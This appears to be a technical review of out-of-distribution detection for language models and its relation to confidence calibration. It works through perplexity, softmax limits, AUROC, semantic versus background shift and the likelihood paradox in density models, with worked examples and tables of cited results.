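# Detecting unfamiliar inputs as a complement to confidence calibration in language models

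## Why confidence needs a second signal

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means deciding whether an input resembles the data a machine-learning model was trained or tested on. For language models, it complements confidence calibration, which concerns how far people can trust the probability a model gives to its own answer. Both help decide whether to show an answer, withhold it, or send the question to a person. Confidence alone is a poor guide when an input is unlike anything in the tests, because the model may then give a high probability to a worthless answer.

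*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) gives an early example from automatic summarisation. The researchers fine-tuned PEGASUS, a summarisation model, by continuing its training on a smaller, more specific set of examples, in this case BBC news articles with short summaries. Then they gave it articles from other publishers. It often summarised CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted". The paper prints two articles that received this summary, both from a collection that combines CNN and the Daily Mail. One is about a man who fled the police by jumping into a Kansas City creek in his underwear, and the other is about a man in Dorset who found a skull-shaped crisp in his packet. Human raters gave each summary 0.2, compared with 0.8 for a sound summary of a football story from the same collection.

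The model's own probabilities did not show that the CNN and Daily Mail articles were unfamiliar. Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give a probability to each token they write. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. It is low when the model gives high probability to its own words, so low perplexity serves here as a sign of confidence. Perplexity was lower on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, which the model's fine-tuning had not covered, than on the BBC articles. By this measure, the model was more confident in its summaries of the unfamiliar articles.

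### Calibration and the data behind it

Confidence is the probability that a model gives to its own answer. Developers can read it off the token probabilities, or ask the model to write a number next to the answer. Confidence is calibrated when it agrees with accuracy, so that of all the answers to which a model gives 80%, 80% are right. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, write the condition as

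Pr(c = 1 | p) = p,

where p is the stated probability and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

If a model assigns 80% confidence to each of 100 answers and 80 are right, it is calibrated at that level. If only 60 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Expected calibration error combines such gaps into one number. The answers are sorted into bins by confidence, and the error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. If the overconfident model also assigns 95% confidence to each of 300 other answers and 285 are right, the second bin has no gap, and the error is 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.05.

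Two models can state nearly the same confidence but differ widely in accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave several commercial models a chart-reading quiz with 102 scored answers each. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated an average confidence of 97.9% and was right 97.1% of the time, while Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro stated 97.8% and was right 84.3% of the time. Gemini's 13.5-point gap is a clear sign of poor calibration. GPT's close match does not prove good calibration, because overconfidence on some answers can offset underconfidence on others.

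A developer can repair this by recalibration: collect questions with known answers, see how often the model is right at each level of stated confidence, and report that figure instead. For Gemini-3.1-Pro on charts, a stated 98% would become something like 84%. The repair holds for the questions behind it. Accuracy at a given confidence is an average over all the inputs that draw that confidence,

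Pr(correct | p) = Σₓ Pr(correct | x) · Pr(x | p),

and the second factor depends on which inputs arrive. Say a support assistant gives 80% to 100 billing questions, of which it gets 95 right, and also to 100 tax questions, of which it gets 65 right. That makes 160 out of 200, exactly 80%, and the assistant passes its calibration test. If next month's customers ask only about tax, 80% now means 65%, though nobody has touched the assistant or the correction.

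Measured calibration varies with the type of question. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models from 2024 and 2025 had an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law-school admission test but mostly underconfident on science trivia and SAT reading questions. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and slightly underconfident on questions such as the colour of a particular Madrid kiosk on a particular day.

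Some calibration methods come with a mathematical guarantee, but the guarantee has the same limit. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tests one such method on languages and subjects other than those used for calibration, a shift that voids the guarantee. The method still beat raw token probabilities under these conditions. When the language changed, its expected calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for raw probabilities. Confidence scores can still be useful without the guarantee, but nobody can say in advance how accurate they will be.

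Finlay and colleagues at Cohere show how uneven the result can be. They trained two models, of 7 and 30 billion parameters, on 30,000 maths problems with numerical answers. Each model states one confidence before reasoning and another after answering. Training rewards the first most when it matches the model's success rate on that problem, and the second most when it matches whether the answer the model gave is right. The researchers used separate maths problems to choose the best version of each model, then tested it unchanged on GPQA (graduate-level science), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). The table gives accuracy and the expected calibration error of the second confidence.

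| Test set | 7B error | 7B accuracy | 30B error | 30B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (training domain) | 0.028 | 78.0% | 0.022 | 81.7% |
| GPQA | 0.093 | 38.2% | 0.025 | 58.0% |
| TriviaQA | 0.082 | 63.0% | 0.111 | 57.0% |
| SimpleQA | 0.296 | 5.0% | 0.399 | 4.9% |

Calibration learned on maths carried over only partly to other domains. Training cut the smaller model's calibration error on SimpleQA from 0.720 to 0.296, which is still more than ten times its error on maths. The larger model kept its calibration almost intact on GPQA but lost it on SimpleQA. Both sets lie outside the training domain, and an operator who saw only the confidence figures could not tell on which set the model was well calibrated.

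Some of this error comes from difficulty rather than novelty. Both models got only about 5% of SimpleQA right, and Michael and colleagues found that overconfidence grows with difficulty even within one kind of question. When they asked models to guess a person's age at death to within a year, stated confidence averaged 34.2%, but the true chance was 9.6%. Hard questions of a familiar kind will produce some of the same error, and a detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss them. The detector's narrower use is to show that an input lies outside the data behind a figure like 0.022, so the figure no longer applies.

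### Why a classifier has no way to answer "neither"

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. It computes a raw score o for each class, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(class j | x) = exp(oⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(oᵢ).

Dividing by the total makes the probabilities sum to one for any input x. *Radial Prediction Layer* (2019) describes the assumption behind this as a closed world, in which every input belongs to one of the classes.

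*A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (Fakour, Mosleh and Ramezani, 2024) gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that receives a picture of a cactus and returns probabilities of 0.15 and 0.85. Raw scores of 10 and 11.73 would give those probabilities, and so would −10 and −8.27, because softmax depends only on the difference between the scores, here 1.73. The probabilities can therefore be the same whether both classes fit the input well or both fit it badly.

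Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, studied the simplest confidence score, the probability a model gives its top class (the maximum softmax probability). Their classifier for handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on images of pure random noise. The paper is still the classic case for using this score to detect novelty, because the classifier tended to be even more confident on real digits, so ranking images by confidence separated most of the noise from the digits. The separation weakens as novel inputs become more like familiar ones. A model that labelled parts of speech in newspaper text had an average confidence of 93% on weblogs, and its confidence scores barely separated the weblogs from the newspaper text.

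Unlike the cat-and-dog classifier, a language model that writes free text can write "I don't know". But at each step it is still a classifier, with the whole vocabulary as its classes. The probabilities of the possible next tokens sum to one, and the model always produces one of them. It writes "I don't know" only if training has made those words probable for that kind of input, and fine-tuning on BBC articles that all come with a proper summary does not make them more probable.

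### How sure of the answer, how usual the input

All of these probabilities concern p(y|x), the probability of answer y given input x. They don't measure p(x), which is how usual the input is. For the cactus, p(x) is close to zero among pictures of cats and dogs, while p(y|x) is 0.85. Whether a fair coin will land heads, by contrast, is an ordinary question, but no answer to it deserves more than 50% confidence.

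Knowing p(x) also leaves some errors undetected. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking which team Lionel Messi plays for. A model whose training ended before 2023 may favour Paris Saint-Germain over Inter Miami. The question is ordinary but its correct answer has changed, so no score for the input will reveal the error.

An engineer building a detector first chooses reference data, the inputs that define what counts as familiar. The detector then gives each new input an unfamiliarity score, which rises as the input becomes less like the reference data. Many scores start from hidden states, the vectors a model computes for each token at each layer. Ren and colleagues averaged the final-layer vectors of an article's tokens into a single vector and compared it with those of 10,000 BBC articles. The score need not estimate p(x),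 the probability of the input, and a generative model's own estimate can be higher for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones. Differences from the reference data that bear on the answer matter more than differences only in style.

Yang and colleagues argue that even very large models, trained on most of the public web, meet rare cases and shifts of subject that their training does not cover. Whether an input is unfamiliar also depends on the reference data. An input can be ordinary by the standards of the web and still be nothing like the 1,000 maths problems on which Finlay and colleagues measured calibration. Their figure's relevance to a new input depends on how closely that input resembles those problems, not the web as a whole.

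The literature on uncertainty similarly distinguishes aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is inherent in the data, as when a phrase has more than one reasonable reading. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data and, unlike aleatoric uncertainty, decreases with more training examples. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model trained mostly on English that is given text in a low-resource language. Ren and colleagues combine perplexity with distance from the reference data because they treat perplexity as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty and distance as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

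The match is rough. Fakour and colleagues show that one kind of uncertainty can turn into the other depending on the choice of features. Two classes that overlap on one measurement look inherently ambiguous. Adding a second measurement may separate them, but it also creates more empty space where the model has no examples. *Position* (2025) goes further and argues that the split is too simple for agents that work with a user over many turns, since such an agent can ask what an ambiguous request meant.

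### Measuring a detector

The usual measure of a detector's performance is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of novel inputs that the detector catches against the share of familiar inputs that it flags by mistake, as the threshold varies. The area equals the chance that a random novel input gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a random familiar one. Suppose three familiar inputs score 1, 2 and 4, and three novel inputs score 3, 5 and 6. The 5 and the 6 are higher than every familiar score, and the 3 is higher than the 1 and the 2 but not the 4. The novel input scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.89.

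An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and a lower score means the method tends to rank unfamiliar inputs as more familiar than familiar ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel's maximum softmax probability scored 0.90 at distinguishing noise from digits, but only 0.61 at distinguishing weblogs from newspaper text. For the BBC summariser, perplexity scored 0.424 on CNN and Daily Mail articles, which is below chance.

AUROC can also measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) reports this for models that pick out names in financial text. A classifier's maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.922 in its own domain, 0.633 on news and 0.615 on tweets. A generative model's confidence had a lower AUROC in its own domain, 0.801, but fell less, to 0.690 on news and 0.721 on tweets. Confidence probes, small models that estimate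 the chance of a right answer from hidden states, have a similar weakness. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), they generalized reasonably well to new datasets within a domain but not consistently to other domains.

AUROC covers every possible threshold, but a deployed detector uses only one. The false positive rate at 95% recall is the share of familiar inputs the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the novel inputs. In the small example, catching all three novel inputs means flagging everything from 3 upwards, including the familiar 4, so the false positive rate is one in three. A detector with no information would flag about 95% of familiar inputs.

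A detector with a respectable AUROC can still flag many ordinary inputs. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) used the maximum softmax probability of a newsgroup-post classifier to detect novel inputs and got an AUROC of 0.827. Catching 90% of the novel inputs meant flagging 42.4% of the ordinary posts. They then trained the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the classes whenever it received a sentence from Wikipedia. The false positive rate fell to 4.9% and the AUROC rose to 0.977, so training can make confidence a signal of some novelty if a developer has suitable outliers. However, an even spread is the closest a softmax classifier can come to indicating that an input belongs to none of its classes, and it produces the same output when it can't decide between known classes.

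Papers differ on which class counts as positive, so their false positive rates may not be comparable. Hendrycks and colleagues treat novel inputs as positive, as does *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026). *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (2022) treats familiar inputs as positive, so its false positive rate is the share of novel inputs the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. Swapping the classes and the sign of the score leaves AUROC unchanged but can change the false positive rate considerably.

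## Deciding what should count as unfamiliar

Someone building a detector for a language model has three obvious candidates for reference data: the pretraining data (the large body of text the model first learned from), the fine-tuning data, and the inputs the finished system is meant to handle.

### One question, three verdicts

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, asked MetaMath, a version of Meta's Llama 2 fine-tuned on maths problems, whether there are nuclear power plants in the US. Its answer began with the claim that 30 of the 50 states have nuclear plants, converted this to 60%, took 60% of 50 to get back to 30, and ended with the claim that the country has 30 nuclear plants.

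The question is ordinary relative to the pretraining data but unfamiliar relative to the maths problems. Whether it is unfamiliar relative to the system's purpose depends on what the operator promised. If the system is a maths tutor, the question is out of scope, meaning the system was not built to handle it. If the system is a general help desk running on MetaMath, the question is what users should be asking, and the operator has picked the wrong model.

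The pretraining standard concerns whether the model could have learned about a subject at all, but it is hard to apply because developers seldom publish their training data. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) therefore uses perplexity as a proxy for unfamiliarity. The researchers checked this proxy on OLMo, whose training corpus is public, and found that a statement's perplexity closely tracked how often its word sequences occur in the corpus. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) instead trained a small model from scratch on simple stories written by GPT-4, then added typos to its input. The typos were new to the model because the stories contained essentially none. Nobody outside the developer can be as sure of what is new to a commercial model.

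Operators usually have their own fine-tuning data. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines novelty separately for each stage of training, because the remedy can depend on the stage. Its example is a coding instruction in an unusual format, which may be familiar from pretraining but unfamiliar to the later stage that taught the model to follow instructions. If the model fails, it has misread the instruction rather than lacked the knowledge, so looking up facts would not help.

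*Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) defines unfamiliar inputs relative to the deployed system. To flag toxic messages, Saghir uses 200 to 250 harmless ones as the reference, although the model has surely seen toxic text in pretraining. A new system has no such sample before launch, so its operator has to collect or write one. Relying instead on the model to keep to its purpose is risky. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tested whether models refuse requests outside an assigned domain, and even the strongest were far from reliable.

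An operator who wants to check a calibration figure needs to use the questions it was measured on as the reference. Whatever the reference, the operator must still decide which differences from it should count. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, imagine a collection of pictures of 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. If half the pictures are dogs and the breeds are equally common within each species, each dog breed makes up 0.05% of the collection and each cat breed 5%. A model that has learned these frequencies will rate any dog 100 times less likely than any cat, which doesn't help someone who wants to detect pictures of horses.

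### Semantic and background features

Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, sort differences by whether they bear on the answer. For a classifier that labels reviews as positive or negative, words such as "best" and "beautifully" are semantic features because they help decide the label. Words that show whether the review is about a film or a book are background features. A semantic shift changes the semantic features, for example by introducing a class absent from training, as when a flight-booking system gets a request for meal vouchers. A background shift changes the background features, as when a classifier trained on film reviews gets book reviews. Many real inputs change in both ways, and the researchers classify each case by the more prominent change.

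This split explains why confidence can miss a background shift. Write s for the semantic features of an input x and b for its background features. If the two are independent within each class, Bayes' rule gives

p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) p(y) = p(b | y) p(s | y) p(y) ∝ p(s | y) p(y).

The last step holds because background features do not depend on the label, so the factor p(b | y) is the same for every class and cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one. Changing "film" to "book" therefore leaves p(y | x) unchanged, but it does change the probability of the input itself, p(x) = p(s) p(b), which contains both factors. The derivation concerns the true probabilities, and a trained classifier that only approximates them may still react to background.

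Arora and colleagues then simulated inputs for which they knew the true probabilities. Each input is a list of 200 numbers and belongs to one of two equally likely classes. The numbers follow Gaussian (bell-curve) distributions with variance 1. The semantic numbers centre on 1 in one class and on −1 in the other, while the background numbers centre on 0 in both. The best possible classifier ignores the background numbers, adds up the semantic numbers and doubles the total to get the log-odds of the first class.

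Suppose that 160 of the numbers are background and a shift adds 1 to each of them. The classifier's output does not change, so confidence has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. But the squared distance from an input to the centre of its class rises on average from about 200 to about 360, and its standard deviation before the shift is only 20. A score based on density would therefore separate shifted from unshifted inputs almost perfectly.

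For semantic shifts, the researchers used 40 semantic and 160 background numbers and varied how many semantic features the novel inputs shared with the familiar ones. Confidence and density both performed at chance when the inputs shared all the semantic features and nearly perfectly when they shared none. In between, confidence generally performed better because density is also affected by random variation in the background numbers.

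### Fourteen pairs of datasets

The researchers ran the same comparison on real text. Their confidence score was the maximum softmax probability of RoBERTa, a language model they fine-tuned as a classifier on the reference data. Their density score was perplexity under GPT-2, a generative model they fine-tuned on the same kind of text. Both models are very small by current standards, at 110 and 117 million parameters.

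In two of the 14 pairs, the novel inputs belong to classes that were absent from the training data. The classifier learned five categories of HuffPost news, or four categories of Wikipedia articles from DBpedia, and then received articles from the remaining categories. The other 12 pairs keep the task but change the source. One task is to classify reviews as positive or negative, using SST-2 (short film reviews), IMDB (long film reviews) and Yelp (business reviews). The other is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentence pairs from SNLI, MNLI and RTE.

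| Reference data | Novel inputs | Confidence AUROC | Perplexity AUROC | Accuracy on reference source | Accuracy on novel inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, 5 classes | News, other classes | 0.789 | 0.602 | | none possible |
| DBpedia, 4 classes | DBpedia, other classes | 0.888 | 0.754 | | none possible |
| SST-2 | IMDB | 0.662 | 0.979 | 93.8% | 92.0% |
| SST-2 | Yelp | 0.575 | 0.987 | 93.8% | 94.4% |
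| IMDB | SST-2 | 0.826 | 0.969 | 95.5% | 89.2% |
| IMDB | Yelp | 0.671 | 0.779 | 95.5% | 95.4% |
| Yelp | SST-2 | 0.859 | 0.989 | 98.2% | 88.9% |
| Yelp | IMDB | 0.618 | 0.866 | 98.2% | 93.2% |
| SNLI | RTE | 0.787 | 0.946 | 90.1% | 67.5% |
| SNLI | MNLI | 0.756 | 0.967 | 90.1% | 77.9% |
| RTE | SNLI | 0.451 | 0.812 | 75.1% | 82.0% |
| RTE | MNLI | 0.555 | 0.814 | 75.1% | 77.3% |
| MNLI | SNLI | 0.561 | 0.757 | 84.8% | 80.4% |
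| MNLI | RTE | 0.765 | 0.680 | 84.8% | 76.5% |

Confidence did better than perplexity on both pairs with unseen classes, and perplexity did better on every change of source except MNLI to RTE. The evidence on unseen classes is thin because there are only two pairs, and the result on one of them, DBpedia, depends on the measure. Perplexity did better there by the false positive rate at 95% recall, though it still flagged 78.3% of the familiar articles. Neither score was reliable on sentences that other researchers had constructed to cause model errors.

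Perplexity can detect a change of dataset even when its flags aren't useful. It separated Yelp reviews from SST-2 almost perfectly, scoring 0.987, but the classifier was right on 94.4% of the Yelp reviews and 93.8% of the SST-2 ones, so the flags marked inputs that the model handles well. Perplexity scored a similar 0.946 at separating RTE from SNLI, but accuracy fell by 22.6 points from SNLI to RTE.

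Confidence followed accuracy much more closely. In the five changes of source that cost the classifier more than six points of accuracy, confidence scored between 0.756 and 0.859. In the other seven, it scored between 0.451 and 0.671. The lowest score came from the move from RTE to SNLI, where the classifier was both more confident and more accurate on the novel inputs. Arora and colleagues suggest that when the shift is mostly in the background, adapting the model to the new domain may be better than detecting the change.

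Some researchers would not count background shift as unfamiliar. Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, count a text as novel only if its label lies outside the training classes. *ClusterMine* (2025) describes an ideal image detector as responding to new classes and ignoring changes of camera, background or style. But new classes can be harder to detect than changes of style. Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, found that when the familiar data were photographs, sketches of familiar objects were easier to detect than photographs of unfamiliar objects, and sketches of unfamiliar objects were the easiest.

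It would be a mistake to ignore background shift when checking a calibration figure, because a change of source can make a confidence score less reliable without adding any new classes. The financial classifier was still doing the same task when its confidence became a much weaker guide to its errors on news and tweets.

### Whether a classifier's features can reveal novelty

Li and colleagues object to detecting novelty with a classifier trained only on familiar classes. The classifier's confidence, as in the cactus example, reflects only the choice among its labels. Distances between its hidden states measure how unusual an input is in terms of the features it learned for telling those labels apart. Neither is the probability that the input comes from a different source, and training does not encourage the classifier to learn the features that would reveal this.

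In one experiment, an image classifier was trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, reached 95% accuracy, and was then given pictures of dogs. The detection method used the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class, which is the distance from the class mean, scaled by how much the reference data varies in each direction. Its AUROC was 0.537, hardly better than chance, because the features that separate cats from trucks and aeroplanes put dogs in the same place as cats.

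Even when the features contain the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, a detector may give it too little weight. With larger image classifiers, Li and colleagues kept only the feature directions that best distinguished a given set of novel images, and the AUROC of the distance rose by more than 0.10 on average. Directions that helped detect one set made others harder to detect, so a builder cannot choose them in advance without knowing which unfamiliar inputs the model will receive. Epistemic uncertainty does not solve the problem either, because it shrinks as familiar training data accumulates, while unfamiliar inputs remain just as possible.

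Their test on language used BART, another pretrained model, trained on MNLI, which was right on 96.3% of familiar examples. A threshold on the maximum softmax probability, set to accept 95% of familiar inputs, also accepted 95.6% of inputs from SNLI, which is no better than chance. This agrees with the 0.561 that Arora and colleagues obtained for the same pair and with their derivation, since SNLI keeps the task and changes the source. Their classifier lost only 4.4 points of accuracy on SNLI, so an operator might be content to accept those inputs.

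Li and colleagues think density estimates have a related flaw. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is novel depends on the ratio p(x | novel) / p(x), and a model of familiar data supplies only the denominator. Suppose familiar inputs are single numbers from a bell curve centred on 0, and novel ones come from a bell curve centred on 2, both with variance 1. A perfect model of the familiar data gives −2 and 2 the same density, although −2 is almost certainly familiar, and using that density to detect novel inputs gives an AUROC of 0.855. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, ranks numbers by how far right they lie, and its AUROC approaches 0.921, the best possible.

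The objection is strongest against narrow classifiers. Li and colleagues accept that broad pretraining helps, because the model learns more features than any one task needs. However, the largest image model they tested still left more than 5% of error that no feature-based method could remove. Training a language model to predict every next token encourages it to represent topic and style. *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (2023) supports this distinction with evidence that fine-tuning gradually destroyed general linguistic information and made background shifts harder to detect.

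Zhang and colleagues partly solve the problem of the missing numerator by using the likelihood under the original pretrained model as a stand-in for text of any other kind. This assumes something about what novel inputs will look like, and the assumption can be wrong, but it makes explicit what the detector is meant to catch. Li and colleagues conclude that the user should define what counts as out-of-distribution.

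### Foreign inputs or wrong answers

Another objection is that novelty is the wrong target even for a detector that finds it perfectly. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that operators want to stop wrong answers. They define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs it gets right,

D = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

where Ω(x) is the correct answer, and would have a monitor flag everything outside it. The scope belongs to a particular model, and it has a clear boundary wherever the right answer is known. Novelty often has none. When the researchers brightened photographs in three steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%, and no step marks the point where the pictures became foreign.

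They also simulated a perfect novelty detector by using the known source of each image. Such a detector should do best on unseen classes, because the classifier always gets them wrong. In most tests with unseen classes, it still missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, and the errors it missed were all on familiar images. It missed more when the novel images were altered versions of familiar ones.

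The share of errors a novelty detector can catch depends on how common novel inputs are. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of 1,000 familiar inputs and also receives 1,000 inputs from unseen classes, all of which it misclassifies. A perfect novelty detector catches 1,000 of its 1,100 errors. If only 100 inputs are novel, the detector catches 100 of 200. A system that seldom receives novel inputs therefore needs another way to find most of its errors.

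Guérin and colleagues note that their argument concerns how to judge a monitor and does not rule out any method. A builder can still use an unfamiliarity score and test how well it detects wrong answers. That test requires knowing the right answers, which is the main reason to keep novelty as a target as well. The flags on the Yelp reviews look needless because researchers had labels showing 94.4% accuracy. Without those labels, an operator would have had no accuracy figure that applied to the reviews, and the flags would have correctly indicated this.

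Confidence is a more direct signal of error than unfamiliarity, but it can fail where the operator needs it most. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) tested language models on biomedical questions far harder than usual. The models' confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of about 0.5, or roughly chance.

Guérin and colleagues recommend excluding from the reference data any inputs that the model gets wrong, which helps with both targets. One of their classifiers misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and these tended to lie far from the others in their class, which enlarged the region that counted as familiar. For one simple monitor, removing such images raised the average share of errors caught from 0.75 to 0.77, while precision stayed at about 0.68.

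### Matching the signal to the expected shift

Arora and colleagues recommend choosing a signal according to the shift one expects. With the evidence above, their advice comes to this:

| Expected change | Signal to start with | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen classes in a familiar style | Confidence, or another score that uses the class labels | Novel classes that share features with known ones |
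| New source, genre or style for the same task | Perplexity or another density estimate | Flags on inputs that the model handles well |
| Both at once | Either, preferably both | Results that look better than they would on subtler shifts |
| Harder questions of a familiar kind | Confidence, after a test on questions that hard | Confidence no better than chance |

Later work on larger models supports the first row in part. Zhang and colleagues tested Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters on CLINC150, a set of assistant requests with 150 known purposes, plus out-of-scope requests. The model's likelihood alone had an AUROC of 0.820. Dividing that likelihood by the pretrained model's raised the AUROC to 0.915, and an older method that used the 150 labels reached 0.982. On SNIPS, which had five known purposes, the ratio scored 0.995 and the labelled method 0.978, so labels seem to help most when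 there are many of them.

The second row is less certain for larger models. When Arora and colleagues used versions of RoBERTa and GPT-2 about three times as large, confidence detected the shift from IMDB to Yelp nearly as well as perplexity did. They suspect that the larger classifier had learned some background features. If so, their derivation describes an ideal classifier better than a large real one. Confidence in generated answers can also be misleading when the source of the text changes. In *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift*, the answers a model gave most consistently across repeated attempts were less reliable than some it gave less consistently, on both news and tweets.

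The scheme fits open-ended systems less well. Nearly everything in a news article can bear on its summary, so there is no clear set of background features. Arora and colleagues also left out inputs meant for a different task, reasoning that users usually know what a system is for. But people type all kinds of things into a chat assistant, like the nuclear question that Zhang and colleagues put to MetaMath. *AP-OOD* (2026) describes a similar case, a recipe sent to a news summariser, and notes that many existing detection methods assume a classifier, which a summariser does not have.

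## Why likelihood can rank a novel input as familiar

Perplexity detected nearly every change of source that Arora and colleagues tried, and the idea behind it is older than modern language models. In 1994 the neural-network researcher Christopher Bishop proposed fitting a density model to a network's training data and distrusting any input that has a low density under that model. An operator might set the threshold at the density that 95% of familiar inputs exceed and treat everything below it as novel. For years, good density models of data as complicated as photographs were very hard to build. Once researchers could build them, the models assigned some novel inputs a higher density than their own training data.

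### House numbers and photographs

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested the proposal with Glow in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* Glow is a normalizing flow, a network that turns images into random-looking numbers through reversible steps, which lets it compute an exact density for any image. The researchers trained it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, then measured the density it gave to images from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

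They report likelihood in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the likelihood divided by the number of values in the image. This is roughly the number of bits that a compression program built on the model would use for each value, so fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Perplexity is another form of this measure, equal to 2 raised to the number of bits per token.

The CIFAR-10 test images took 3.464 bits per dimension to encode, and the house numbers took only 2.389. An image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so the average house number took about 3,300 fewer bits than the average test photograph. Under Bishop's rule, it would count as very familiar. The same thing happened when Glow was trained on FashionMNIST, a set of pictures of clothing. The FashionMNIST test images took 2.958 bits per dimension, and handwritten digits from MNIST took 1.833.

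The whole distribution of scores had shifted, so a few odd images did not cause the gap. Averaging five separately trained models left it almost unchanged. The gap was also present throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have helped. The PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from earlier ones much as a language model predicts tokens, gave the same result. So did the variational autoencoder, which describes an image by a set of hidden variables and can only approximate its likelihood.

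The effect is not symmetric. A Glow model trained on house numbers does not assign CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood than house numbers. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, measured both directions with a newer flow, ResFlow. The table gives the AUROC for detecting novel inputs by their low likelihood. CIFAR-100 is another set of photographs, and CelebA contains celebrity faces.

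| First dataset | Second dataset | First as reference | Second as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.028 | 0.995 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.016 | 0.999 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.880 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.635 | 0.582 |

When the novel inputs are house numbers, the ranking is almost completely reversed. When the reference data is clothing, ResFlow detects most digits as unfamiliar, although Glow ranked them as more familiar than clothing. The failure therefore depends on the model as well as the data.

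### Simple data are cheap

Part of the explanation needs no flaw in the model at all. Suppose p is a perfect model of the familiar data, and the inputs come from another source q. Their average cost in bits is

Σₓ q(x) log₂(1/p(x)) = Σₓ q(x) log₂(1/q(x)) + Σₓ q(x) log₂(q(x)/p(x)) = H(q) + KL(q‖p).

H(q) is the entropy of q, a measure of how varied its data are. KL(q‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra cost of using a model of the wrong source. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sources are the same. Familiar data therefore cost H(p), and novel data are cheaper on average whenever

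H(q) + KL(q‖p) < H(p).

Only the KL term measures the mismatch between the two sources. If the novel data are simple enough, their low entropy can outweigh it.

A coin lands heads with probability 0.9. Heads has a surprisal of log₂(1/0.9) = 0.152 bits and tails 3.322 bits, so the average is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits per flip. A two-headed coin is a different source, but under the first coin's probabilities each of its flips has a surprisal of only 0.152 bits. Bishop's rule would therefore rank 100 heads in a row as the most familiar result of 100 flips, although the first coin produces that run with a probability of only about 0.00003.

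The asymmetry also appears with coins. Suppose the familiar coin lands heads 90% of the time and the novel coin 99%. Under the familiar coin's model, the novel coin's flips have an average negative log-likelihood of 0.184 bits, lower than the 0.469 bits for the familiar coin's own flips, so the rule fails. If the 99% coin is the familiar one, its own flips average 0.081 bits and those of the 90% coin average 0.677 bits, so the rule works.

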